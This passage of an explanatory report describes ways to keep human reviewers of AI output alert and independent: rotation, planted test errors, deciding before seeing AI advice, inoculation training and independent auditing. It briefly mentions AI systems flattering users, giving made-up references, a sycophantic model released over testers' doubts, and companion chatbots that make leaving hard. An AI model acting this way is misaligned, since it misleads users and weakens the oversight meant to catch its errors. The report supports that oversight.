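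Rules about feeds and chatbots may also restrict speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own standards as protected expression. It left open whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave. Pure engagement ranking is close to this, so rules against it may survive in court where rules about content would not. In an early 2025 ruling in a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

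The Chinese draft shows why the objection matters, because alongside its rules on dependence it banned content that endangers national security or spreads rumours. A government that protects users by deciding what a companion may say can use the same power to control opinion. Design rules, such as a requirement to let people leave, carry less of this risk than rules about what a chatbot may discuss.

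Measures aimed at overseers largely avoid the problem. Airlines forbid pilots to drink before a flight, without restricting alcohol for everyone else. A company could likewise ban personal phones from the room where people monitor an AI system, without restricting what staff do at home. In Castelo and colleagues' experiment, two weeks without mobile internet improved attention slightly. Nobody seems to have tested whether a ban during working hours would help people catch AI errors.

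### Rotation and rest

EU aviation rules normally limit airport staff to about 20 minutes of continuous work on X-ray images before they switch tasks. The rule fits laboratory studies such as Mackworth's, in which a half-hour break restored performance. Rotation protects attention whether lapses come from fatigue or the temptation of a phone.

Having two reviewers check cases in different orders does not help everywhere. In English breast screening, two experts usually read each woman's scans. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues ran a large trial, *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms* (2016), to see whether the experts would catch more cancers if one read each batch in reverse order, so that the two would be tired during different cases. Among about 1.2 million women, the experts found cancer in 0.88% with the reversed order and 0.87% with the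 usual one, a difference that could easily be chance.

These experts were probably not losing enough attention for the new order to matter. Before designing a rota to address lapses in attention, a company should therefore check whether its reviewers miss more errors late in a session. Rotation also has a drawback for skilled work, since a reviewer who changes tasks every 20 minutes may never understand a complicated system well.

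### Planted errors

People often miss things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues later found the same tendency in newly trained airport screeners.

Airports counter this with threat image projection, software that sometimes inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener misses it, the system alerts them at once. The method keeps targets common enough that screeners expect them, and lets managers see how many threats each person misses.

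The same method could work for reviewing AI outputs. If a reviewer reads 200 outputs a day and one in 1,000 contains an error, she sees only about four errors in 20 working days, too few to measure how well she catches them. If her employer adds ten outputs with planted errors each day, she reads 5% more and sees 200 planted errors over the 20 days. If she catches 160, her employer can estimate her detection rate for such errors at 80%, give or take 6 percentage points.

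Planted errors would also show why a team's reviewers miss errors. If reviewers catch fewer after lunch, the cause may be fatigue. If they catch fewer only when reviewing systems they chat with all day, the cause may be attachment or deference to those systems.

Planting errors in AI output to test reviewers fails if the reviewers learn to recognise the planted errors. An advanced AI may also make mistakes that nobody thought to plant, so a reviewer could score well on the test and still miss them. Expecting more errors can lead reviewers to reject more good outputs. Someone also has to make sure that no planted error reaches a customer. Companies that hire people to label data already mix in questions with known answers, but there seem to be no published trials with professional AI overseers.

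### Deciding before the AI does

A reviewer who writes down her own answer before she sees the AI's can't simply adopt it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar methods with 199 people online. Participants replaced ingredients in meals with healthier ones, and a simulated AI gave them advice that was sometimes wrong. People who had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it followed wrong advice less often than people who saw it at once with an explanation. But participants tended to like the most effective methods least. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy thinking hard.

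People seem to grow attached to an answer once they have given it, so experts who answer before seeing an AI's advice may rely on it too little. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

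Deciding first therefore suits cases where the AI's errors are serious and people can do the task well without it. It is a poor fit where the AI is usually better than the reviewer or produces 10,000 outputs a day. Deciding first also gives people practice, which might slow their loss of skill, but neither experiment lasted long enough to test that.

### Training people to resist

Parasuraman and Manzey found that warnings alone do little against automation bias. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes letting people experience AI failures instead. The idea comes from inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. According to the theory, someone who meets a weak version of a misleading argument and works out what is wrong with it should resist a stronger version later.

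In the best-known large test, which concerned misinformation, researchers showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques, such as scapegoating, to about 5.4 million people as YouTube ads. Viewers became slightly better at recognising the techniques, and each view cost about five cents. However, recognising a technique in a quiz is easier than resisting it in a long conversation with a chatbot the user likes.

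Komissarov teaches courses in which students encounter made-up references and flattering agreement, and practise deciding whether to accept an answer, check it or ask an expert. He observed informally that students first trusted AI too much, then grew frustrated, and finally became more selective. He acknowledges that nobody has tested whether inoculation works against AI, and that his courses deal better with mistakes in using AI than with feelings towards it. The courses may therefore help more with deference than with attachment.

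Some evidence comes from older machines. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail, though still not thoroughly enough. The experiment was small, but it supports the idea that people learn caution better from experiencing failures than from being warned about them.

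Training could also make people suspicious of good advice, so a trial should count the correct answers people reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

### Auditors and independence

An auditor who doesn't depend on the company can check both the AI system and the people who oversee it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a trial of more independent auditing at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

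The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to have an independent audit every year, but the platforms choose and pay the auditors, much as factories in Gujarat did before the trial. Assigning auditors at random would be an easy improvement. For AI companions, an independent body could publish ratings of how hard each app makes it to leave, as Euro NCAP rates cars for crash safety.

But pollution is easier to measure than dependence or poor oversight, because a second inspector can repeat a chimney reading with the same instrument. Two auditors may disagree about whether a chatbot's goodbye was friendly or manipulative. Auditors would also need access to the company's experiments, since outsiders rarely have enough data to measure effects on users.

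The same reasoning applies to reviewers inside a company. If a safety tester's bonus depends on how many people use the product, she has a reason to doubt her own concerns. The company could remove that conflict by keeping growth figures out of decisions about her pay and promotion, and by not overruling her solely because engagement rose. Such rules might have given more weight to the concerns of the OpenAI testers who doubted the sycophantic model. Nobody appears to have tested this separation in an AI company. The main risk is that reviewers separated from the product team hear about changes too late to stop them.
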